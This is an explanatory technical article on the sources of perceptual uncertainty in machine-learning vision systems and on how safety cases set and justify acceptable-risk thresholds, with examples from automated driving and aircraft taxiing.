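# Perceptual uncertainty in machine-learning vision for safety-critical systems: its sources, and how to argue that it is acceptably low

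## What perceptual uncertainty is and where it enters a learned vision system

Perceptual uncertainty is the incomplete knowledge of the true state of the world that remains after a perception system has processed its sensor data. For example, a camera on a car records an image, and software turns it into a description such as "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead, standing still". Any part of that description may be wrong, and there is no correct description to check it against while the car is moving. If the pedestrian is actually walking into the road, the car may hold its speed when it should brake.

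Older software followed rules that engineers wrote, but much of this software comes from machine learning, in which engineers give a program many examples and it adjusts itself to them. Railways, aviation and medicine face the same problem as carmakers wherever a learned vision system can contribute to an injury. Developers cannot eliminate the uncertainty, so anyone who builds or assesses such a system has to show that what remains is acceptably low, and to do that they need to know where it comes from. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) names seven sources.

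### How a vision model learns, and what its developers must show

Developers usually train vision systems by supervised learning. People collect images and label what each one shows, for instance by drawing a box around every pedestrian. A neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, takes an image and outputs a guess. The training program compares the guess with the label and adjusts the values slightly so that the next guess on a similar image is closer to the label. After many passes, the developers freeze the values. They then run the network on a test set of labelled images kept out of training and count how often its output matches the label. Once in use, the system receives new images that have no labels.

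In a learned vision system, no engineer writes down the rule that separates a pedestrian from a lamp post. As Kläs (2018) points out in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, this means that developers can specify the expected behaviour only in part and cannot assure that the component will behave as expected in every case. So they limit their claims about its behaviour to an operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions (roads, weather, light, speed, place) for which they design the system. One example is motorways in daylight, without snow, at up to 100 kilometres an hour.

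Within that domain, they must give their assessor a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, call this an "assurance argument" and adopt an international standard's definition, which requires the document to be auditable and to set out its evidence and assumptions. The conclusion always concerns residual risk, the risk that remains after the developers have applied all their measures.

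The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a broken part or a software bug, but a learned vision network can miss a pedestrian while every part works as built. A newer standard, ISO 21448 on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such hazards, where a condition on the road (low sun, an odd costume) exposes a weakness the function had from the start.

### Why metrologists estimate uncertainty instead of accuracy

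Metrologists, who study measurement, faced the same difficulty decades ago. They address it with the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM). A joint committee of international standards bodies, the JCGM, maintains the guide, and the full text is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008).

Accuracy means closeness to the true value, but people measure a thing because they don't know its true value. The GUM therefore uses accuracy only as a qualitative term. One instrument may be called more accurate than another, but its accuracy may not be reported as a number of units. The JCGM's entry on *measurement accuracy* in the official vocabulary of metrology states that accuracy "is not a quantity", and a 2016 note adds that no established method exists for giving it a numerical value.

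Uncertainty can be quantified because it describes what the measurer knows. The GUM defines it as a parameter that describes the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to the measured quantity. The official introduction to the GUM (JCGM, 2023) describes it more plainly as the doubt about the true value that remains after making a measurement. A result may happen to be very close to the true value and still have a large uncertainty. A small stated uncertainty also doesn't guarantee a small error, since the person who calculated it may have overlooked an effect.

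The procedure runs as follows. The measurer lists every source of doubt and gives each a standard deviation, either from repeated observations or from other knowledge such as a calibration certificate. Then the measurer combines them. For a result y that depends on two inputs, the rule is

u²(y) = a²·u²(x₁) + b²·u²(x₂) + 2ab·u(x₁, x₂)

Here u(x₁) and u(x₂) are the standard deviations of the inputs, and a and b are how much y changes per small change in each. The last term contains the covariance, which is positive when the errors in the two inputs tend to be in the same direction. JCGM warns that omitting an important source of uncertainty, or a dependency between sources, can lead to a wrong decision about whether an item meets its specification.

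Czarnecki and Salay treat perception as a form of measurement of the state of the world, and conclude that engineers should identify and assess the sources of its uncertainty as rigorously as a calibration laboratory does. Accuracy on the test set is then one observable input to the estimate of uncertainty, alongside others such as the quality of the test set and how well it represents the conditions the system will operate in.

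Suppose a classifier agrees with the label on 99 per cent of 10,000 test images. Sampling theory gives a 95 per cent interval of about 98.8 to 99.2 per cent. If one label in 200 is wrong, the true accuracy on those images could differ from the measured figure by up to half a percentage point, more than twice the half-width of that interval. If the test set has no night scenes, the interval does not apply to night driving. Test accuracy can be measured only because the labels stand in for the truth, so it cannot be measured this way on the road, where there are no labels.

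The GUM's approach transfers only partly to perception, because it deals mainly with well-defined physical quantities that have an essentially unique value. A pedestrian's distance and speed are such quantities, but the class "pedestrian" is what metrologists call a nominal property, a category without size or order. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025), a paper from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, starts from the problem that metrology has yet to define uncertainty for such properties. A category has no standard deviation, so Czarnecki and Salay describe uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible states of the world, which works for both categories and numbers. The GUM's formula for combining uncertainties is harder to adapt. It needs a known, differentiable function that links inputs to result, and nobody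 can write a pedestrian detector's output as such a function of "label quality" and "coverage". Perception engineers can still borrow metrology's requirement to list the sources of uncertainty and look for dependencies among them, but they will need another way to combine the uncertainties.

### One pedestrian on the perception triangle

To find the sources of perceptual uncertainty, Czarnecki and Salay draw perception as a triangle, loosely modelled on the one linguists use to relate a word, an idea and a thing. Its three corners are real situations, sensor data such as camera images and radar returns, and the concept, which defines what the system must perceive and its attributes. For example, they define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider, and the attributes that matter for driving include pose, extent, movement and activity.

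The concept of a pedestrian directly determines which things in the world count as pedestrians. Perception must go the other way, from the situation to the concept, and can do so only indirectly. Sensors turn the situation into data, and an algorithm turns the data into a filled-in instance of the concept.

A pedestrian standing at the roadside illustrates the triangle. The true state is a speed of zero, but no part of the car has access to it. Light and radar echoes reach the sensors, and the algorithm turns the resulting data into an estimate. In the slides of a later talk, *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, Czarnecki gives the estimate as "walking, speed 0.1". This is a misperception, an output that differs from the true state. A misperception is hazardous if it can lead to harm in that situation. This one may well be harmless, because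 a car that allows for a slow walker will usually also be safe around someone standing still, but mistaking a walking pedestrian for a stationary one is worse.

An algorithm can also output a set of credible states, in this case both "standing" and "walking slowly", with a stated level of confidence that the set contains the true state. If it outputs only its best guess, engineers have to assess the uncertainty from test results. How much uncertainty they can tolerate depends on what is being perceived. Czarnecki and Salay contrast minor road roughness, which affects only comfort, with a large pothole, which affects safety.

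With machine learning, there are two triangles, one for development and one for operation. The development triangle has the same three corners as before, but its situations are a finite set that someone chose to record, so they can express only part of the meaning of "pedestrian". Human labellers link the recorded data to the concept, and training turns the data and labels into a model. In the operation triangle, the situations are whatever the car encounters, the sensors are those on the customer's car, and the trained model replaces the labellers in linking data to the concept. Czarnecki and Salay assume that the model no longer learns during operation.

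### Seven sources and how they feed one another

Each of the seven factors has a place on this pair of triangles.

- Conceptual uncertainty (F1) sits at the concept corner, which both triangles share. The definition leaves room for different readings, so that two competent people can disagree about who counts as a pedestrian.
- A coverage gap (F2) sits at the corner of recorded situations. Some situations of use are missing from the training and test data, or are too rare in them.
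- Scene uncertainty (F3) belongs to the situation itself, in development as in operation. Distance, darkness, clutter or occlusion (one object hiding another) limits what anyone could make out.
- Sensor limits (F4) lie on the path from situation to data. Information goes missing through a sensor's range, resolution, noise, calibration or placement.
- Labelling uncertainty (F5) lies between the recorded data and the concept. Labellers disagree or slip, and their labels serve both for training and for testing.
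- Model uncertainty (F6) belongs to the trained model: doubt about what it has learned and what it will output. The type and size of the model, the training data and the training procedure all affect it.
- Operational-domain uncertainty (F7) lies between the two triangles. Situations or sensors in use may not match those in development, and a camera that a garage has refitted at a slightly different angle is already a mismatch.

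Most of these have a counterpart in the GUM's list of common sources of uncertainty, which includes an incomplete definition of the quantity, unrepresentative sampling, poor knowledge of environmental conditions, finite resolution, and personal bias in reading a dial. The GUM illustrates the first with a steel bar about a metre long. If an engineer wants its length to the nearest millimetre, "the length of the bar" is a sufficient definition. To the nearest micrometre, the definition must also state the temperature and pressure, because both affect the bar's length. Similarly, a definition of "pedestrian" that is adequate for counting people in a shopping street may be too loose for deciding when to brake. F7 has no close counterpart in the list, because a metrologist evaluates the measurement at hand, whereas a vision model applies what it learned in one set of places to another.

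The factors can worsen one another. For example, the definition above leaves it unclear whether a child on a kick scooter is a rider (F1). The team gathering data therefore does not know whether to look for such scenes and records few of them, which worsens F2. Some labellers mark the child as a pedestrian and others do not, which worsens F5. Poor light (F3) and a coarse camera (F4) increase the disagreement, because labellers, like the model, work from the recorded data. Training on a few contradictory examples then leaves the model's behaviour towards children on scooters largely to chance (F6). The test set came from the same process, so it also contains few such children, with inconsistent labels, and the test accuracy barely reflects the problem.

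Czarnecki and Salay state the main links in this chain: F1 worsens F2 and F5, the scene and the sensors add to F5, and F2 worsens F6 and, through it, the overall uncertainty. On the last link, they write that perceptual uncertainty is "reduced" when situations are missing or too few, but they must mean "increased".

The links between these factors correspond to positive covariance terms in the GUM. An engineer who gave each factor its own budget line and summed the lines as if they were independent would therefore underestimate the total uncertainty. The links also mean that settling who counts as a rider lowers several factors together.

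### Other ways of dividing the uncertainty

Several other classifications compete with this list. The most common one in machine learning distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that no further data will remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce. For example, a pedestrian half hidden by a van in fog creates aleatoric uncertainty, while a wheelchair user creates epistemic uncertainty for a model whose training data included none. This classification is appealing partly because engineers can compute an estimate of each kind. In the method Czarnecki shows in his slides, they average many predictions for the same image, measure the uncertainty of that average, and subtract the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. The difference measures how much the predictions disagree, and it counts as epistemic uncertainty.

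Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the observer. Gansch and Adee (2020) illustrate this in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* with a deterministic universe of two planets. An observer who applies Newton's laws can calculate where each planet will be. An observer who only records how often a planet appears in each region of space gets probabilities, and to that observer the planet's position at any instant is random. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for a chosen model. Much the same is true for a chosen set of sensors, since a pedestrian whom a camera cannot see in the dark may be clearly visible to a heat sensor.

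Gansch and Adee then add a third kind, ontological uncertainty, which is complete ignorance of some relevant aspect of the system. Suppose there is another planet that nobody suspected. Observations start to contradict both models, and collecting more of the old data does not fix either one. In their perception example, a developer expects 60 per cent of encounters to be with cars and 30 per cent with pedestrians, and leaves 10 per cent for objects that fit none of the classifier's categories. The system reports nothing for 4.5 per cent of the cars and pedestrians and for 70 per cent of the unknown objects. The unknown objects make up a tenth of all encounters but about 63 per cent of those the system fails to report. The numbers are invented (one row of their table adds up to 0.9 instead of 1), but the proportion explains why Gansch and Adee treat this kind separately. The remedy is to study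 the domain again and extend the list of categories. Czarnecki and Salay mention such "unknown unknowns" in a single sentence under F2.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning Applications* (Kläs and Vollmer, 2018) arranges uncertainty in three layers, like an onion. As Kläs explains it, the core is model fit, the error that the model makes under good conditions. The next layer is data quality, the extra error that comes from a blurred or badly lit input. The outer layer is scope compliance, the likelihood that the current input belongs to the population for which the developers tested the model. A German traffic-sign reader is out of scope on an American road. It can also go out of scope in Germany, which introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017 alone. The correct answer then changes although the image may look the same, a case that the seven factors do not explicitly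 cover. Disputed definitions and wrong labels do not fit naturally into any of the three layers.

Burton and Herd adapt a scheme from research on decision-making and place uncertainty in the environment, in the observations of it, and in the technical system that interprets the observations. They examine what this means for a safety case. When the environment is complex, people intend more for the system than they manage to specify, which Burton and Herd call a semantic gap. The specification can then be wrong even if the model meets it perfectly. They call doubt about the safety case itself "assurance uncertainty".

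The table sets the four schemes beside the seven factors. The correspondences in the third column are approximate.

| Classification | Kinds of uncertainty | Nearest factors | What it shows that the seven factors miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric and epistemic | Randomness; lack of knowledge | F3 and F4; F2 and F6 | Whether more data would help |
| Gansch and Adee | Aleatoric; epistemic; ontological | As above, with the unknown part of F2 and F7 as ontological | That things absent from the developers' picture of the world call for a remedy of their own |
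| Kläs and Vollmer | Model fit; data quality; scope compliance | F6; F3 and F4; F7 | How much doubt attaches to one particular output, and that correct answers change with time |
| Burton and Herd | Environment; observations; technical system | F1, F3 and F7; F2, F4 and F5; F6 | That the specification and the safety argument can themselves be at fault |

Statisticians have criticised the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the theory behind it has not reached a commonly accepted standard and that the literature often leaves both the definitions and the causes unclear. It adds that researchers have focused on methods for quantifying the two kinds and largely neglected where the uncertainty comes from, including the quality of the data. Wrong labels, for example, count as aleatoric noise if the training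 set is taken as fixed, but as epistemic uncertainty if a manager can pay a second labeller to check them.

For an engineer writing a safety case, this is a reason to work from a list of sources and use the other schemes to check it. Classifying an uncertainty as "epistemic" does not show what to do about it, whereas F5 points to the labelling team and F4 to the sensor supplier. However, the list has no built-in test of completeness, and comparison with the other schemes has already revealed omissions.

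### What the 2018 paper leaves open

Czarnecki and Salay describe their paper as a position paper. They report no experiment and do not quantify or rank the factors. They suggest ways to assess each factor, and want F3, F4, F6 and F7 measured in operation as well as during development, but they leave a systematic analysis of how to measure the factors and their effects to later work. They also leave open how to eliminate or reduce each factor, how to mitigate its effects where neither is possible, and what form of argument and evidence would support a claim about perceptual uncertainty in a safety case.

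The triangle shows a single act of perception, but a car combines several sensors and takes new readings many times a second. Czarnecki acknowledges this in his slides and asks engineers to consider uncertainty for the complete, fused perception and over time, because different pieces of information become certain after different delays. If the camera misses a pedestrian in one frame, the next frame or the radar may detect them, and whether that is soon enough depends on the car's speed.

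## Choose the level of risk that counts as acceptable

A safety case concludes that the residual risk is acceptable, so someone must first decide how much risk is acceptable. Engineers call the chosen level the acceptance criterion, or the threshold. Different standards call a risk below it acceptable, tolerable or reasonable. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a proposed common vocabulary for risk in automated driving, treats the three words as synonyms.

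### A threshold, an estimate and a margin for doubt

One way to estimate the risk, which *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes, is to divide driving into scenarios, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". For each scenario the assessor needs its exposure e (how often the car meets it), the probability p of a crash when it does, and the consequence c of that crash. The estimated risk is the sum over all scenarios in the operational design domain:

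R = Σ e·p·c

The assessor compares R with a threshold T in the same unit, for example deaths per million kilometres. Because R is only an estimate, the comparison also needs a margin m:

accept only if R + m ≤ T

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example without the margin. An organisation sets a risk threshold of 0.25 for a new AI system, estimates the system's risk score at 0.18 from tests and field data, and accepts the system because the score is below the threshold.

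Suppose the score is the share of test runs that end in failure, and the organisation saw 18 failures in 100 runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval is then about 0.12 to 0.27, so the true failure rate could well be above the threshold of 0.25. With 180 failures in 1,000 runs, the score is still 0.18, but the interval narrows to about 0.16 to 0.21. Comparing only the score with the threshold gives the same result in both cases. Lee and colleagues ask for confidence intervals elsewhere in their paper, so the example is a simplification, but anyone who copies it into a safety case will leave out the confidence interval, which is the most important part.

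The margin also has to cover problems besides sampling error, such as wrong labels or missing night scenes, because more runs of the same kind will not fix them.

A system can therefore fail the test because it is too dangerous, or because nobody knows enough to say that it isn't. Czarnecki and Salay describe system safety engineering and assurance as having "different, but complementary" aims. In their account, system safety engineering aims to reduce risk to an acceptable level, while assurance aims to reduce uncertainty about whether the car will behave acceptably safely.

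The developer with 18 failures in 100 runs could lower the car's top speed. This would probably make crashes rarer and milder, but the developer would learn nothing about the vision system. It might even add to the uncertainty, because the old test results came from a faster car. Another 900 runs would not change the car, but they would bring the whole interval below the threshold if the failure rate stayed at 0.18. They might instead show that the true rate is nearer 0.26, in which case the developer would have to change the car.

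### Where the thresholds come from

Aviation regulators set a probability limit for each level of failure severity. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure, which usually means the loss of the aircraft and many deaths, must have an average probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The limit is one in ten million for "hazardous" failures and one in 100,000 for "major" ones.

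Regulators derived the strictest figure from the accident record. Historically there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one per ten million flight hours for all system failures combined. The regulators then guessed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit by 100, which gave one per billion flight hours for each failure.

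Car developers have no such table. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, leaves them to define and justify their own acceptance criterion. The standard lists four principles they may base it on and permits others, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains.

Under the principle of **minimum endogenous mortality**, which comes from European railway engineering, a new technical system should not add noticeably to the lowest rate of death from causes such as disease. That rate is roughly 2 in 10,000 a year, found among children of about 5 to 15. Because people are exposed to many technical systems at once, the railway standard EN 50126 allows each system a twentieth of that rate, or one death per 100,000 people a year.

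**Globally at least as good.** Under this principle, which engineers usually call GAME or GAMAB after its French initials, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. The principle requires a comparable predecessor with a known safety record.

**As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).** This principle defines a band of risk between an upper and a lower limit. Risk above the band is unacceptable whatever the benefits. A hazard inside the band may be accepted if its risk is as low as reasonably practicable, according to *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020). For members of the public, Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets the upper limit at an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 and the lower limit at 1 in a million. As safety technology gets cheaper, developers must do more to reduce risk. If an affordable thermal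 camera would prevent many night-time collisions with pedestrians, a developer who leaves it out may fail this test even if the risk is well inside the band.

A **positive risk balance** requires an automated car to cause less harm than human drivers do. The idea comes from the ethics commission of Germany's transport ministry, which concluded in 2017 that licensing automated cars is unjustifiable unless they promise at least some reduction in harm. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the human record as about one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in Britain. Opinions differ widely on how large the improvement must be. One report cited in the paper supports deploying the cars once they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers. A survey-based study found that the public might tolerate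 cars four to five times as safe, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe.

The choice of principle can decide whether a system counts as acceptably safe. In 2023, road traffic in the United States killed about 12 people per 100,000. An automated fleet that replaced every driver in the country and matched that death rate would be at least as good as the existing system, but it would exceed the railway engineers' limit about twelvefold.

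ISO 21448 uses automatic emergency braking to show how to derive a criterion. The hazard is that the system brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and a car behind runs into it. In the example, unintended braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. To set this limit, the developer divides the total distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues read the example as an application of positive risk balance.

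As an invented example, 200,000 collisions in 600 billion kilometres is one collision per 3 million kilometres. The standard suggests using the highest plausible distance and the lowest plausible number of collisions, which makes the criterion stricter. In some of those collisions, the driver in front had good reason to brake. If that is true of half of them, the developer leaves them out and the figure becomes one collision per 6 million kilometres. A safety factor of 2 raises this to one per 12 million. These two adjustments make the criterion four times as strict, so a safety case should justify each one.

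Betschinske and colleagues point out that the benchmark is too strict in one respect, because many unintended brakings cause no collision. They add that it is too lax in another, because the system can't prevent every rear-end collision, so allowing it to cause as many as humans do could still make the roads less safe.

They know of only one alternative to the four principles, a proposal called "Effectively No Fleet Incidents". According to Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025*, a conference preview, the proposal counts violations of a car's safety goals and weights each violation by how critical the goal is. A developer may then use a less stringent number for a less critical goal.

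### What the law requires

Regulators have mostly preferred a general criterion to a numerical limit. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examined UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping and EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles, as both stood in February 2025. Both treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline. Only the EU regulation ties its criteria to the system's operational design domain, and the review counts the lack of this link in the UN regulation as a weakness.

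That omission could change whether a system is judged acceptably safe. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the turnpike, the safest type. A car that used only the turnpike, and drove no better than the human drivers there, would appear to be about five times as safe as a human if it were compared with drivers on the most dangerous type of road.

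The UN lane-keeping rule also applies to single events. Slides from 2020, published by SIP-adus, Japan's national research programme on automated driving, give the wording of the time: the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For a car that cuts in ahead, the rule defines "preventable" numerically. Once the other car is 30 centimetres inside the lane, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is greater than

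v/(2·6) + 0.35 seconds

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 metres per second squared is just enough, and the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before the brakes act. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour), the result is about 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres. If a car crashes because its vision system recognised the intruding car too late, it has broken the rule, even if its average record is good.

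Koopman and Widen describe ALARP as the primary criterion in Britain. For self-driving vehicles, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a benchmark, the safety of "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver. In the United States, as Koopman and Widen described the system in 2024, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no authority approves a car before release. Lawmakers are still revising these rules, so a safety case has to name the version it relies on.

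Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that the residual risk is judged acceptable, both for each hazard and overall (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026, *Acceptable Misalignment*). The Act gives no figure for acceptable risk and does not fully specify how to judge it. As passed in 2024, it leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own approval laws, so Article 9(5) applies more directly to other products, such as medical imaging software.

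### The dispute over one average figure

Supporters of judging automated cars by their average risk argue that if the cars would reduce road deaths even slightly, every year of delay means more people die. They add that developers shouldn't hold back a good system just because it isn't perfect.

Koopman and Widen consider a positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. One reason is that developers can't measure it when they most need to. At the time of their paper, robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each, far too few to compare with the American human rate of one death per 74 million miles. Waymo, the American robotaxi operator, announced in July 2025 that it had passed 100 million driverless miles. Even over that distance, we would expect only one or two deaths at the human rate.

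Injuries and minor damage are more frequent than deaths, so comparisons based on them become possible earlier. However, predicting deaths from minor crashes assumes that the ratio between the two stays constant. One faulty software update, installed in every car at once, could change that ratio.

Comparing averages can also lead people to credit the wrong component for a safety gain. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars with 10 per cent fewer deaths than the existing fleet, entirely because they have emergency braking that older cars lack. Switching on the automation makes each car slightly more dangerous, but the comparison with older cars hides this. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". Comparing the automated car with the same model driven by a human in the same conditions would avoid the error.

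The more fundamental objection is that total harm can fall while some people face more risk. Koopman and Widen quote another researcher's example in which automated cars save 1,000 occupants but kill 100 additional pedestrians. This saves 900 lives on balance, but it makes passengers safer by putting pedestrians at new risk. A 2020 European Commission ethics report recommended that no category of road user should face a greater risk, even if total harm falls. A vision system can easily shift risk in this way. If it detects adults well and wheelchair users badly, an average dominated by adults will barely reflect the problem.

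Koopman and Widen concede that avoiding risk transfer, by requiring that no group be worse off, arguably limits the safety benefit of the technology. Checking that requirement also takes a lot of data. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a million encounters with pedestrians include only 1,000 with wheelchair users, and the interval for that group will be about 30 times as wide as for pedestrians overall. Assessors therefore have to choose in advance which groups to check separately, and obtain extra test data for them.

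Courts judge a driver's negligence by what happened in the particular case, so a long record of good driving does not excuse someone who runs a red light and kills a pedestrian. Koopman and Widen want the same standard for computer drivers. They would also count crashes that are legally the other driver's fault. They imagine robotaxis that are hit from behind twice as often as human-driven cars, perhaps because they brake for no visible reason. There would be more crashes even though the robotaxis were never legally at fault.

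The public is also unlikely to accept further victims of a known, recurring fault that the developer could fix at reasonable cost, even if total casualties are falling. American regulators don't wait for casualty totals before acting. For example, Tesla had to recall cars that rolled through stop signs. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* extends the point to incidents without injury, such as blocking a fire engine or passing a stopped school bus, which never appear in casualty figures.

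The University of York post *How safe is safe enough?* compares relying on an overall risk balance to "average utilitarianism", which judges outcomes by their average, regardless of who gains or loses. It warns that this approach would depart from how engineers already argue that vehicle electronics are safe, and that it may not be accepted when an automated car directly causes an avoidable death.

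Waymo replies that developers don't have to choose between judging average outcomes and judging single events. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) call this a "false choice" and describe the company's twelve release criteria. One criterion uses an average, comparing predicted collisions per million miles at each level of severity with a human benchmark adjusted for comparable conditions. Several others address what this average can hide.

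| What an average can hide | Waymo's criterion | What the company examines |
|---|---|---|
| More risk for people outside cars | Vulnerable road user interactions | Results near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, against targets that depend on the context |
| Negligent driving | Rules of the road compliance | Scores in test scenarios, and rates of compliance against targets |
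| Poor reactions to other people's mistakes | Collision avoidance testing | Crashes and injuries in simulated conflicts, against a reference model such as a sober, attentive human driver |
| A known weakness left in place | Verification and validation | The risk from every requirement without a passing test; anything above "very low" goes into risk management |
| Rare crashes with severe injuries | High severity assessment | Coverage of foreseeable scenarios, and how often new ones turn up |
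| Cars that stop and block traffic | Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars, against targets |

This answers much of the criticism in principle. Favarò and colleagues also accept that nobody can yet combine all the different risks into one number, so the company uses both measurements and qualitative judgement.

Waymo publishes no targets for its criteria, so an outsider can see which questions its reviewers ask but not what result would stop a release. The categories are also broad, so results could be good for pedestrians on average but bad for wheelchair users. An assessor would need the targets and a breakdown of results by group before giving the criteria much weight as evidence.

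### Who has the standing to set the threshold

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes how two internal bodies, a Safety Framework Steering Committee and a Safety Board, check that residual risk stays in line with targets the company fixed beforehand. Fixing the targets first is good practice, because a developer who already knows the estimate can always choose a threshold just above it, but it leaves open who should choose the targets. Waymo chooses its own, and in Lee and colleagues' example the organisation that wants to deploy the system also sets the limit of 0.25.

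The developer profits from releasing a system, while pedestrians who never agreed to the risk bear part of it. Van Lier and colleagues argue that whether a risk is justified depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or redress. They also distinguish acceptance from acceptability. People may put up with a technology because they lack information or have no realistic alternative, but that doesn't make the risk fair. High ridership would therefore be weak evidence that a robotaxi is safe enough, particularly because it also puts people other than its riders at risk.

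Engineers have tended to leave open what level of risk is acceptable. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), which proposes a structure for safety arguments, states that acceptance criteria should follow stakeholders' expectations. It distinguishes "global" criteria for the vehicle's overall risk from "scenario-based" ones for particular situations. But stakeholders can disagree about either kind, and someone has to settle the disagreement. Favarò and colleagues expect industry and regulators to eventually agree on minimum benchmarks, once they have agreed on what to measure.

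A public authority has the best claim to set the overall risk limit and to name the groups that must not be made worse off, because it is accountable to both passengers and pedestrians. Where the authority has set only a general standard, such as "absence of unreasonable risk", the developer has to propose a number. The safety case should then state who chose the number, on what principle, and which tests had not yet been run at the time, so that an independent assessor can reject the threshold as well as the estimate of the system's risk.

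## Turn the acceptable risk into a requirement on perception

An acceptance criterion limits harm, for example deaths per million kilometres or failures per flight hour. Engineers cannot test a vision network directly against such a figure. They need a perception requirement, which limits particular perception errors, for example by setting the share of images in which the network may miss a sign. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a paper on monitoring automated vehicles, calls translating high-level goals into low-level specifications a major open issue for the car industry.

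*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives a full worked example from aviation, which starts from a hazard and derives the number of images in which a neural network is allowed to fail. A forward-facing camera on an aircraft films the ground during taxiing, and the network looks for No Entry signs, which mark areas closed to aircraft. If it finds one, the system warns the crew.

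### From a missed warning to a miss rate per image

Pai first classes the severity of a failed warning as "minor", because the pilots still look for the signs themselves and the warning only helps if they are distracted. American aviation guidance allows a minor failure a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The same network would need a stricter limit in another role. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar sign reader in three uses. It needs the lowest level of development rigour if it only informs the pilot, the next level if it triggers warnings or automatic braking, and one of the two highest if the aircraft taxis by itself.

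Analysts next use a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the failures that could cause it, to divide the permitted probability among those failures. Pai takes his figures from an earlier study of the same system, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). The permitted probability that the learned component misses a sign is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight includes two No Entry signs, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 5,000. He states this limit per taxi operation, but the halving makes it in effect a limit per sign.

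Analysts normally assign probabilities in a fault tree only to random hardware failures, not to software, because software always produces the same output for the same input. A trained network does too, but Pai argues that it can still have a failure probability. Each kind of image appears with a certain frequency in use, so wrong outputs do too, and Pai treats their long-run frequency as the probability of failure.

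The system examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in any 6 or more of them. Pai lists the data behind the number 12 without repeating the derivation, but one can roughly reconstruct it. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by at most 6 metres per second squared. The aircraft travels 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 more while it brakes. If detection begins 85 metres from the sign, that leaves 19 metres for examining images. The aircraft covers that distance in about 1.2 seconds, so the system would have to examine about ten images a second.

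The system misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more of the 12 images. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and the images are independent, the binomial formula gives

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. Pai plots this probability against p and finds that it reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p ≈ 0.124. To leave a margin, he requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, which gives a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ of missing the sign, a quarter of the limit. The network must therefore detect the sign in at least 90 per cent of the test images that contain one.

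The 2024 assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues had arrived at a looser pair of numbers, a miss rate of 0.19 with only 5 detections needed. Pai reports that they used the Poisson distribution and acknowledged that the binomial is more precise. The Poisson is an approximation for rare events among many trials, so it does not suit 12 images and a miss rate of almost one in five. With the binomial formula, their numbers give about 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs, twice Pai's limit. To meet that limit with 5 detections, the miss rate could be at most about 0.17.

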